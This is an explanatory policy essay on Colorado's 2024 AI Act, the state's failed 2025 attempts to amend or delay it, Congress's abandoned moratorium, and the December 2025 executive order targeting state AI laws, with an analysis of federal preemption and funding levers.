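# Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its AI Act and federal pressure on state AI laws

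## What Colorado's 2024 law required and how federal power can reach it

The Colorado AI Act was a state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, schooling and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, but it never took effect. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order (the December order) that singled the law out for criticism. Three months later a working group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed one. The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Did the president's criticism lead to the replacement, and what should other states infer from it?

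The dates alone don't show why a state gave up a law. It may have done so because the federal government has the power to cancel the law, because keeping it became expensive, or for its own reasons that predate any federal threat. Telling these apart requires knowing what the law contained and what the federal government can lawfully do about a state law it dislikes.

### Who and what the 2024 Act covered

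The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (the 2024 Act) put duties on developers and deployers. A developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who built an AI system, or who deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer was anyone doing business in the state who used a "high-risk" system. If a Denver retailer with 200 employees licensed software that scores job applicants, the software company would be the developer and the retailer would be the deployer.

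A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one, regardless of the model's size or sophistication. A consequential decision materially affected whether a Colorado resident obtained something, or its cost or terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. So the retailer's applicant scores would have counted even if a manager read every file and made the final choice.

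The Act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded many ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and spell-checkers, unless somebody used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, and so did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. A separate, much lighter rule applied to all AI systems intended to interact with consumers, not just high-risk ones. Businesses offering these systems had to tell consumers they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

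### The duty of reasonable care

The 2024 law mainly required businesses to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers were responsible only for risks from a system's intended and contracted uses. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, depends on how a business acted given what it knew or should have known. A bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

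The rest of the Act spelled out what careful behaviour required. The software company in the example would have had to give the retailer a summary of the system's training data, an account of its known limitations and foreseeable discrimination risks, a description of how the company had tested for and reduced those risks, and instructions for using and monitoring the system. It would also have had to post a public statement about its high-risk systems. If it learned that a system had caused, or probably caused, algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to inform the state attorney general and every known deployer.

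The retailer's duties were heavier:

- It had to run a risk-management programme, which had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.
- It had to complete an impact assessment for the software, repeat it every year, and do so again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its performance and known limits, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination with the steps taken against it, and the plan for monitoring.
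- Before a decision, it had to notify the applicant that the system was in use, explain in plain language what the system was and give a contact.
- After a rejection, it owed the applicant the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what data it had processed. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.
- It had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it used, check each one at least annually for algorithmic discrimination, and report any that it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

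Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public summary if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices, offer appeals and make reports.

If the attorney general sued, a developer or deployer that had followed the Act's requirements had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume the business had been careful unless the state showed otherwise. A business also had a defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and a matching international standard, or with an equivalent. This defence was narrower than a right to cure, because the attorney general could sue without first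 warning the business and waiting.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Individuals could not sue under it, but they kept their existing rights. A rejected applicant could still bring an ordinary employment discrimination claim, and the retailer could not invoke the presumption against that claim.

This is a lot of paperwork for a business that wants to sort résumés, and people who opposed the federal campaign could also dislike the law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, called the documentation rules "headache-inducing" and the law as a whole "pretty bad", but argued that most of the federal legal theories against it were weak.

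### "Unlawful" differential treatment or impact

Everything above depends on the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered any situation where relying on an AI system led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of an actual or perceived protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, age, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited English proficiency, along with any other classification that state or federal law protects.

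"Treatment or impact" covers two concepts from discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender's model lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. For example, hiring software might reject everyone with a year-long gap in employment. If women more often leave work to care for children, the software will reject more women, and the employer will need to show that the gap matters for the job.

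A company that removes race and sex from a model's inputs does much to prevent disparate treatment. This does little to prevent disparate impact, because other inputs, such as a postcode or an employment history, can correlate with the protected trait. Finding a disparate impact requires comparing outcomes by group, and reducing it requires changing the system with those groups in mind. Federal officials later attacked the disparate impact half of the definition. The Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI in April 2026 and argued that making companies prevent "unintentional disparate impact" violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

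The word "unlawful" narrowed the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. A disparity between groups counted only if it was unlawful, and civil rights law permits many disparities that have a good enough business reason. Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), quoted the phrase "differential treatment or impact" but omitted "unlawful," the word directly before it. Bullock relied on that word to argue that the Act added no new category of forbidden outcome.

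I think that reading is right as far as the definition goes, but the duty of care complicates it.

The Act did not define "unlawful," and it required businesses to guard against foreseeable risks of discrimination, usually before any court had ruled on the disparity in question. A cautious company might well have corrected for disparities that a judge would later have allowed.

The Act also exempted some uses of high-risk systems from counting as algorithmic discrimination. A business could use one for the sole purpose of testing itself for bias. Another exemption covered use for the sole purpose of expanding "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The retailer might, for instance, use a system to aim job advertisements at groups that rarely applied. Without this exemption, choosing an audience by race or sex could count as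 disparate treatment. The wording covered widening the pool but did not mention choosing among the people in it, and "sole purpose" was a strict condition. The Justice Department nonetheless described the exemption as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms and made it the other half of its equal protection claim.

### How Washington can act against a state law

A federal statute is the most secure way to displace a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication. It preempts expressly when a statute bars states from regulating a subject. Preemption is implied where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room (as in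 nuclear safety), where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress's purpose matters most to courts. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

As of December 2025, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and an attempt earlier that year to impose a moratorium on state AI laws had failed.

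Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given them. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's rule that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone preempt" a state's valid legislation until Congress confers that power. The rule comes from a 1986 case against the Federal Communications Commission, one of the agencies to which Trump's order assigned a role. A binding regulation can preempt state law, but a policy statement explaining how an agency reads a statute generally cannot do so on its own, as Bullock pointed out. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies claim large new powers under old statutes.

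Companies and the Justice Department can challenge state laws on constitutional grounds without an act of Congress, because the Constitution itself binds the states. The December order emphasized the argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant commerce clause, that applies even where Congress has not legislated.

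The dormant Commerce Clause mainly restricts protectionist laws, which favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. Courts can also strike down an even-handed law under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The regulation in *Pike* would have made a grower pack Arizona cantaloupes inside Arizona. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that large effects on pork production in other states were not enough alone to strike down a California animal welfare law.

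Colorado's law looks fairly safe by these tests. It protected Colorado residents and applied equally to local and out-of-state firms. Bullock expected it to survive a Commerce Clause challenge, and Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a briefing for Vermont legislators, thought such challenges to state AI laws would probably fail. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that in *Pataki*, a case from the early internet, a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else. It adds that companies can now make that distinction and routinely adapt their products to the laws of different places.

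That argument is stronger against some of Colorado's duties than others. A retailer can show a notice or offer an appeal to Coloradans alone. But a developer that must examine its training data and test for bias will probably do this once, for a product it sells across the country, so Colorado's rule would affect what buyers in Texas receive. Since *Ross*, though, that effect alone is not enough to invalidate a law. A challenger would need evidence that the law's burden is far out of proportion to its benefit.

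Other constitutional claims do not require courts to weigh commercial burdens. A challenger can argue that forced disclosures violate the First Amendment. It can also argue that a law violates equal protection, as the Justice Department did in 2026. The 2024 Act disclaimed any obligation that would impair freedom of speech but had no similar clause for equal protection.

Funding is the least direct of the federal government's tools. Congress may attach conditions to the money it grants to states. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Congress must authorise each condition, which must relate to the programme's purpose and be clear enough for a state to make an informed choice. The president cannot add new conditions on his own. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation, which had tried to make its grants depend on help with immigration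 enforcement. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

Trump's order threatened to withhold grants from part of a $42.45 billion broadband programme over states' AI policies. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) reported that legal experts thought this could conflict with the Spending Clause. But Bullock noted that a state's challenge would be difficult because the broadband statute shields the government's funding decisions from much of the usual court review, and thought the outcome could not be predicted. Bullock also considered the funding threat the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because losing money for years during a lawsuit might deter even a state that would eventually have won. The threat could therefore have influenced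 Colorado even if it was unlawful.

### Why the order did not cancel the law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can override state law when it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president, but no statute gave Trump the power to set aside state AI laws, and the December order cited none. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and restrict broadband money, two agencies to consider preemption, and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. Each instruction relies on one of the routes above and has the same legal limits.

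So the executive order of 11 December did not change the 2024 Act. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, advised companies that state duties would stay enforceable until a court blocked them or Congress preempted them. A Colorado General Assembly staff memo, *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the order had singled out Colorado. It also reported that experts at a January 2026 briefing for state legislators had concluded that the order created administrative obstacles for states and would probably end up in court.

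## Colorado's failed repairs and Congress's failed moratorium, May 2024 to October 2025

When Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act on 17 May 2024, he attached a letter objecting to it. Joe Biden was president then, and the federal campaign against state AI laws had not begun. Over the next seventeen months, Colorado's legislators tried several times to narrow or delay the Act, and Congress considered blocking it. This history helps in judging the effect of the December order, because the closer Colorado already was to a narrower law, the less of the outcome the order can explain.

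### The governor's signing letter

Polis wrote that he was signing the bill "with reservations", partly because of how it treated intent. Laws against discrimination usually target deliberate conduct, he wrote, but this bill worked by "regulating the results of AI systems use, regardless of intent". He urged legislators to reconsider that approach before the Act took effect, according to *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which quoted his letter with approval. Polis overstated the contrast, because federal employment law has covered unintended effects since the 1970s. But the Justice Department made a similar objection in court in 2026, two years after Polis raised his under President Biden.

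Polis also disliked the Act's "complex compliance regime" and feared that differing state laws would slow innovation and competition. He asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". Such an approach would have displaced the law he was signing. If Congress did not act, he wanted Colorado's legislators to amend the Act, The Sum & Substance reported in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

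Polis signed the bill after it passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7. Its duties would not begin until 1 February 2026, which he told reporters left "ample time" for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). His administration had earlier asked the main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, to change the bill to create a task force instead. To address concerns about a patchwork of state laws, Rodriguez had worked with Connecticut state senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. Connecticut's governor then threatened a veto, and Colorado went ahead alone.

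Industry was less united on the law than the later fights suggest. The Colorado Technology Association, which represented more than 300 companies, told Polis that the drafting was "rushed" and that consumers would appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not tell which decisions involved discrimination. Workday, which sells human resources software, congratulated Polis on the law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted stronger enforcement but called the bill as good as he could hope for, given that it grew out of model legislation "written by an HR tech company". Workday said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado.

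### The task force of 2024–25

In the same session, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) had also passed a bill that turned an existing task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, to work out changes to the Act. Rodriguez chaired it, and the Act's main House sponsor, Representative Brianna Titone, was vice chair. The 26 members included industry lobbyists, the head of the state chamber of commerce, a union lobbyist, consumer advocates and academics. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

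The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (February 2025) sorted the proposed changes by how close members were to agreement. Members expected to agree, with more time, on a more precise definition of consequential decisions, on the lists of exempt tools, on what developers must tell deployers, and on when deployers must repeat their impact assessments.

They were deadlocked on more basic matters, including the meaning of "substantial factor", which determined how many systems the Act covered, and the duty of reasonable care, including whether to have one at all. They also disagreed about the small business exemption, a right to cure, trade secrets, consumer appeals and the start date. They saw room for a deal on the definition of algorithmic discrimination, but only as part of a larger bargain over what companies had to do to prevent it. So the provisions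 that federal officials later attacked were already in dispute inside Colorado ten months before the December order.

### SB 25-318

In late April 2025, Rodriguez and Titone tried to break the deadlock with their own bill, *Senate Bill 25-318*. As introduced, it would have abolished the duty of reasonable care and redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. The bill named six statutes as examples.

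The second change would have clarified the word "unlawful", which the Act did not define. Companies could still have been liable for unintended effects under some of the named statutes. But with the duty gone, they would have had less reason to correct disparities that no court had found illegal. The Act's sponsors proposed this before the House moratorium, the federal Action Plan or the December order.

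The bill made other concessions to business. It would have delayed most duties until January 2027, ended developers' obligation to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, and exempted many developers who release their model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to use. It would also have removed the right to appeal "competitive" decisions, so an applicant could not have appealed when a job went to someone else.

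SB 25-318 would also have required companies to cover accessibility, unfair trade practices and labour law in their impact assessments, and to give rejected consumers more information. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025), businesses could have defended themselves against an alleged violation only if it was inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 customers. The staff expected the bill to save the state about $72,000 in its first year, mostly because the probation service's computer systems would no longer count as high-risk. That estimate doesn't include what businesses would have saved or spent.

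The bill had its only hearing on 5 May, two days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nobody testifying in favour. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Three groups representing technology companies and banks asked for amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, was neutral.

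KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) describes the arguments. The banks' representative said banks would have to notify customers each time they blocked a card payment as suspected fraud. Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, said industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still could not agree internally. Rodriguez asked the technology association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill. Rodriguez then asked the committee to shelve his own bill, and it voted 5-2 to do so.

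Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have enforced the Act, was also dissatisfied. In 2024 his office worried that the original bill contained too few guardrails. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the new bill "inadequate" to fix the Act's "unintended and problematic consequences". He recommended a delay if legislators could not make substantial changes in the time left.

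### The plea for delay

Later on 5 May, Polis and Weiser wrote to legislators asking them to postpone the Act until January 2027. Senator Michael Bennet, Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, and Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, also signed. All six were Democrats, and Bennet and Weiser were running to succeed Polis. They wanted time for a framework that would protect privacy and fairness "without stifling innovation or driving business away from our state". Colorado's other senator, John Hickenlooper, declined to sign. His office said he knew from his time as governor that it can be unhelpful when federal officials step into state business.

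The next night Representative William Lindstedt tried to attach the delay to an unrelated bill about the attorney general's duties in sharing evidence. The House had to give that bill preliminary approval before midnight. The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) recounts how Titone talked for most of an hour and then, with Representative Yara Zokaie, offered further amendments until the deadline passed. Titone argued that companies had already had plenty of time and that if they got more, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

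By the spring of 2025, Colorado's most prominent Democrats wanted to postpone the Act. They failed because its sponsors resisted a long delay and nobody had a rewrite that both business and consumer groups would accept.

### Congress tries a moratorium

Within days, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, the final House wording covered systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. That exemption would not have protected the 2024 Act, which relied on civil enforcement. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025.

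Polis supported the moratorium. His office said that he favoured "pre-empting state law for several years" while Congress wrote a national standard, though he would have preferred less than ten years, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). This was consistent with his 2024 signing letter but went further. The letter had asked for federal protections to replace the states' laws, whereas the moratorium would have stopped enforcement immediately, with no guarantee that federal protections would follow.

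Weiser opposed the ban for that reason. He and the attorneys general of Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general against it, and he called it "a huge mistake" in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025). Eleven days earlier, he had asked legislators to delay the 2024 Act, so he was not defending that law as it stood. When Congress returned to the idea of a ban late in 2025, Weiser accepted in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that federal law could displace state law in most areas if it offered robust protection and let state attorneys general enforce it.

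The Senate's milder version would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Early on 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision by adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

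The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep a version of the moratorium, voted to remove it once negotiations had failed. Without the moratorium, Colorado's Act was still due to take effect in February 2026.

Three weeks later, on 23 July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which said that the federal government should not direct AI-related money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* noted that the same sentence also called for Washington to respect states' rights. The plan told the White House budget office to work with agencies so that they consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants. The trade publication CFO Dive pointed out that the plan did not define "burdensome" or say which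 grants counted as AI-related. Cody Venzke of the ACLU told CFO Dive that the plan was "a significant threat" because its breadth might put so many grants at risk.

The plan put some federal pressure on states before December, and legislators could have been considering it when they met in August. But Polis and Weiser had each asked for both a rewrite and a delay before the plan existed.

### The August special session

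In May Polis had said he would not recall the legislature for the AI law alone but would include it if legislators had to return for another reason. Trump's tax law provided that reason by opening a $1 billion gap in Colorado's budget, according to Axios' *Colorado's special session ends in acrimony over AI, harassment claim* (2025), and Polis called legislators back for 21 August. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) had reported the possibility of using a special session to change the AI law a month earlier. Federal policy thus helped reopen the Act that summer through its effect on the state's finances rather than through a demand about AI.

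Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, wanted to repeal the Act and rely on existing consumer protection law. A Senate committee rejected his proposal on the first day by three votes to two, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). Two competing bills would have rewritten the Act, and negotiations over them produced a tentative deal on Sunday, 24 August. Rodriguez said businesses, consumer advocates, labour and educators supported the deal, and KUNC (2025) reported that some in the technology industry did too.

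The deal collapsed over who would pay for violations. Rodriguez's compromise would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the full amount from either one. The one that paid would then have had to recover a share from the other. If the Denver retailer misused its applicant-scoring software and a court held both the retailer and the developer responsible, the attorney general could have collected everything from the developer, even if the retailer was mostly at fault.

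A developer with thousands of customers would therefore have carried some risk from the conduct of each one. The case for the rule is that a developer can understand and test its system, while a small employer often can do neither, and that the threat of paying in full gives the developer a reason to choose and supervise its customers carefully. Both arguments have force, which helps explain why a few days of bargaining did not settle the dispute. The March proposal would instead divide liability by each party's share of the fault.

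Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment, but too late to save the deal, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. He blamed the largest technology companies, saying "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". This is one negotiator's view of his opponents, but The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) also identifies liability as the obstacle.

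With no agreement on substance, Rodriguez reduced his bill, SB 25B-004, to a change in the law's start date. Legislators disagreed about the date too. Titone wanted May 2026, because too long a delay would let the parties drift away from negotiations, as Kiowa County Press reported. The House first voted for 1 October 2026, then accepted the Senate's choice of 30 June. It passed the bill 48–14 on 26 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The delay gave legislators one more regular session, starting in January 2026, to agree on a replacement.

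### Polis convenes a working group

Polis discussed the law again on 30 September at an AI conference in Denver. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported from the event that opposition from technology companies had changed his mind about the Act. His signing letter suggests a smaller shift, from accepting the law in the hope that it would be repaired to seeking a replacement.

In October he assembled the Colorado AI Policy Work Group to end the stalemate by agreeing on a framework that legislators could pass in 2026. He drew its members from business, education, consumer, labour, civil rights and privacy circles. They included Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, who had served on the earlier task force. The chamber publishes The Sum & Substance, so that site's reporting on the talks is well informed but comes from one side of the negotiations. It describes business and technology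 groups often opposing civil rights and labour groups, with liability, appeals and several definitions as the hardest topics.

Polis chose the new group's members himself, and they met in private, as Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, also noted. By contrast, the legislature had created the earlier task force by statute, two legislators had led it, and staff had posted its presentations, meeting summaries and draft recommendations online. Meeting in private may have made it easier for the new group's members to compromise, but it also makes the effect of the December order harder to trace, because the order came about two months into the talks and outsiders could not see whether anyone's position changed afterwards.

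## The December 2025 executive order and what agencies did with it

The governor's working group was about a month into its talks when the Trump administration took up state AI laws again. On 18 November 2025, the president posted on Truth Social that "overregulation by the States" was endangering the economic growth that AI investment had produced. The next day, the administration circulated a six-page draft of an executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025).

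### The leaked draft and the defence bill

The newsletter Transformer published the draft, and a transcription appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Rumored Trump EO*. The draft criticised California and Colorado by name. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most powerful models write and publish safety protocols, and the draft dismissed the reason for the law as a "purely speculative suspicion" about catastrophic risk. It said Colorado's law might force AI models "to embed DEI in their programming" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion, a frequent target of the administration). The draft blamed both laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that somebody was using fear of AI to obtain rules that suited them.

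Congress was meanwhile considering preemption for the second time that year. Technology companies, with support from the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The provision would have overridden most state AI laws without setting any federal rules to replace them, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. The final text of the bill did not include it.

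The White House had apparently paused the draft order while this went on, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed a revised version on 11 December, nine days after Scalise's remark. He asked federal agencies to do what Congress had just declined to do, using only the powers Congress had already given them.

### The order and its sentence on Colorado

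The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints about state AI laws: they create 50 different sets of rules, which is hardest on start-ups; they increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and some reach beyond the state's borders.

Trump's example for the second complaint was "a new Colorado law banning 'algorithmic discrimination'", which he claimed "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that companies can avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The next section examines whether that is true. The order no longer referred to DEI, California or regulatory capture. Bullock thought the change lowered the odds of federal action against California's law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The wording about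 Colorado was milder, but the odds of action against its law did not fall in the same way, because it was now the only law the order named.

The order's one-sentence policy statement calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order tells agencies to act against "onerous" state laws that conflict with that policy but never defines the term. Its new title made it sound more like a plan for federal rules than it was. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lattof, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislators, pointed out that the White House kept the draft's blunter title in the order's web address.

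Most of the order consists of instructions to agencies. Few of them had produced anything by 17 March 2026, when the working group released its proposal:

| Instrument | Legal basis in the order | Deadline | Position on 17 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Interstate commerce, existing federal regulations, or any other ground | 10 January 2026 | In existence since 9 January; no suit over Colorado's law |
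| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | Statute on the department's telecommunications functions | 11 March 2026 | Missing |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | Funding provisions of the broadband statute | 11 March 2026 | Missing |
| Conditions on other grants | Each agency's discretion over its own grants | None | Review with no fixed end |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | None cited | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock not yet running |
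| Federal Trade Commission statement | Federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 | Missing |
| Proposal for Congress | None needed | None | Three days from release |

### The Justice Department's task force

The task force was the only agency measure completed on time. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, created it on 9 January. The attorney general or a deputy of her choosing would chair it. Its members came from the department's leadership offices, its Civil Division and the office of the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. When S&P Global Market Intelligence asked about the task force in early March, the department pointed to the January memo and declined to say more.

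The memo repeated the order's three grounds for suing. The first was that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Bullock traced this argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which set it out in September 2025. The firm argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, probably won't deliver the large safety benefits claimed for them, so the burden on commerce outweighs the benefit. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgement. New York's legislature had made the opposite one, and in *Ross*, the 2023 pork case, the Supreme Court said such choices usually belong to elected representatives.

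The more basic problem with the second ground, conflict with existing federal regulations, was that few federal AI regulations existed. A company facing high costs from a state law could also have sued on this ground without waiting for the Justice Department, but Bullock knew of none that had done so against the best-known state laws.

The third ground covered any law "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgement. Bullock expected little from it, because people had been looking for a way around Congress for months and the best theories were already public. But the equal protection argument that the Justice Department made in court against Colorado in April fits only this ground. Bullock may still be right that the other two grounds are weak, but he had not discussed equal protection, so his analysis would not have prepared readers in Colorado for that argument.

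### The list that did not appear

Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. At a minimum, the department had to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It could also name state laws it thought promoted innovation.

Much of the order depended on this list, which would identify possible targets for the task force, determine which states lost broadband money, and trigger a deadline for the Federal Communications Commission. Bullock assumed the list would include Colorado, given the order's opening section.

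On 19 February 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and put Colorado's law first among those they wanted on the list. Evans (2026) called its requirements "vague, duplicative, and technically infeasible". Much of the letter's case against the law drew on the words and actions of Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed it. It cited his reservations in 2024, his wish for a federal law that would supersede state ones, and the failure of his August special session to fix the Act.

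The letter also cited an estimate that the Act could lead to 40,000 fewer jobs and reduce state GDP by more than $4 billion by 2030. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank that favours free enterprise, had published the estimate the day before the special session opened. Evans did not explain the institute's method or mention any benefits of the law to weigh against the estimate, so it is better evidence of the lobbying than of the law's economic effects.

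The deadline passed on 11 March without a list. *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (Seddiq, 2026) reported that dozens of states were still working on new AI rules that day. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) told clients on 1 April that the deadlines had passed and that states were waiting for clarity. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had still not completed or announced the list, and that its spokespeople had not replied to questions. So no federal agency had formally found Colorado's law to be onerous when the working group published its proposal on 17 March, six days after the deadline.

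Axios called the agencies' assignments hard and the timetable short, since the new policies had to be able to survive in court. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, so the delay doesn't show that the administration had lost interest. The working group's members still had to guess what the list would contain, but the order's opening section gave them good reason to expect Colorado on it.

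### Colorado's broadband money

The order's most concrete threat concerned the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divided the money among 56 states and territories in 2023. In June 2025 the NTIA rewrote the programme's rules to cut costs and withdrew approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning anything other than building networks. That left about $21 billion with no settled use.

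Trump told NTIA to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The threat did not cover money for building networks.

Colorado's share of the programme was $826.5 million. Under its final plan, the state would spend $420.6 million to connect about 96,000 homes and businesses, roughly half by satellite, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Colorado Overview* (2026). That left $405.9 million, or 49 per cent of the allocation.

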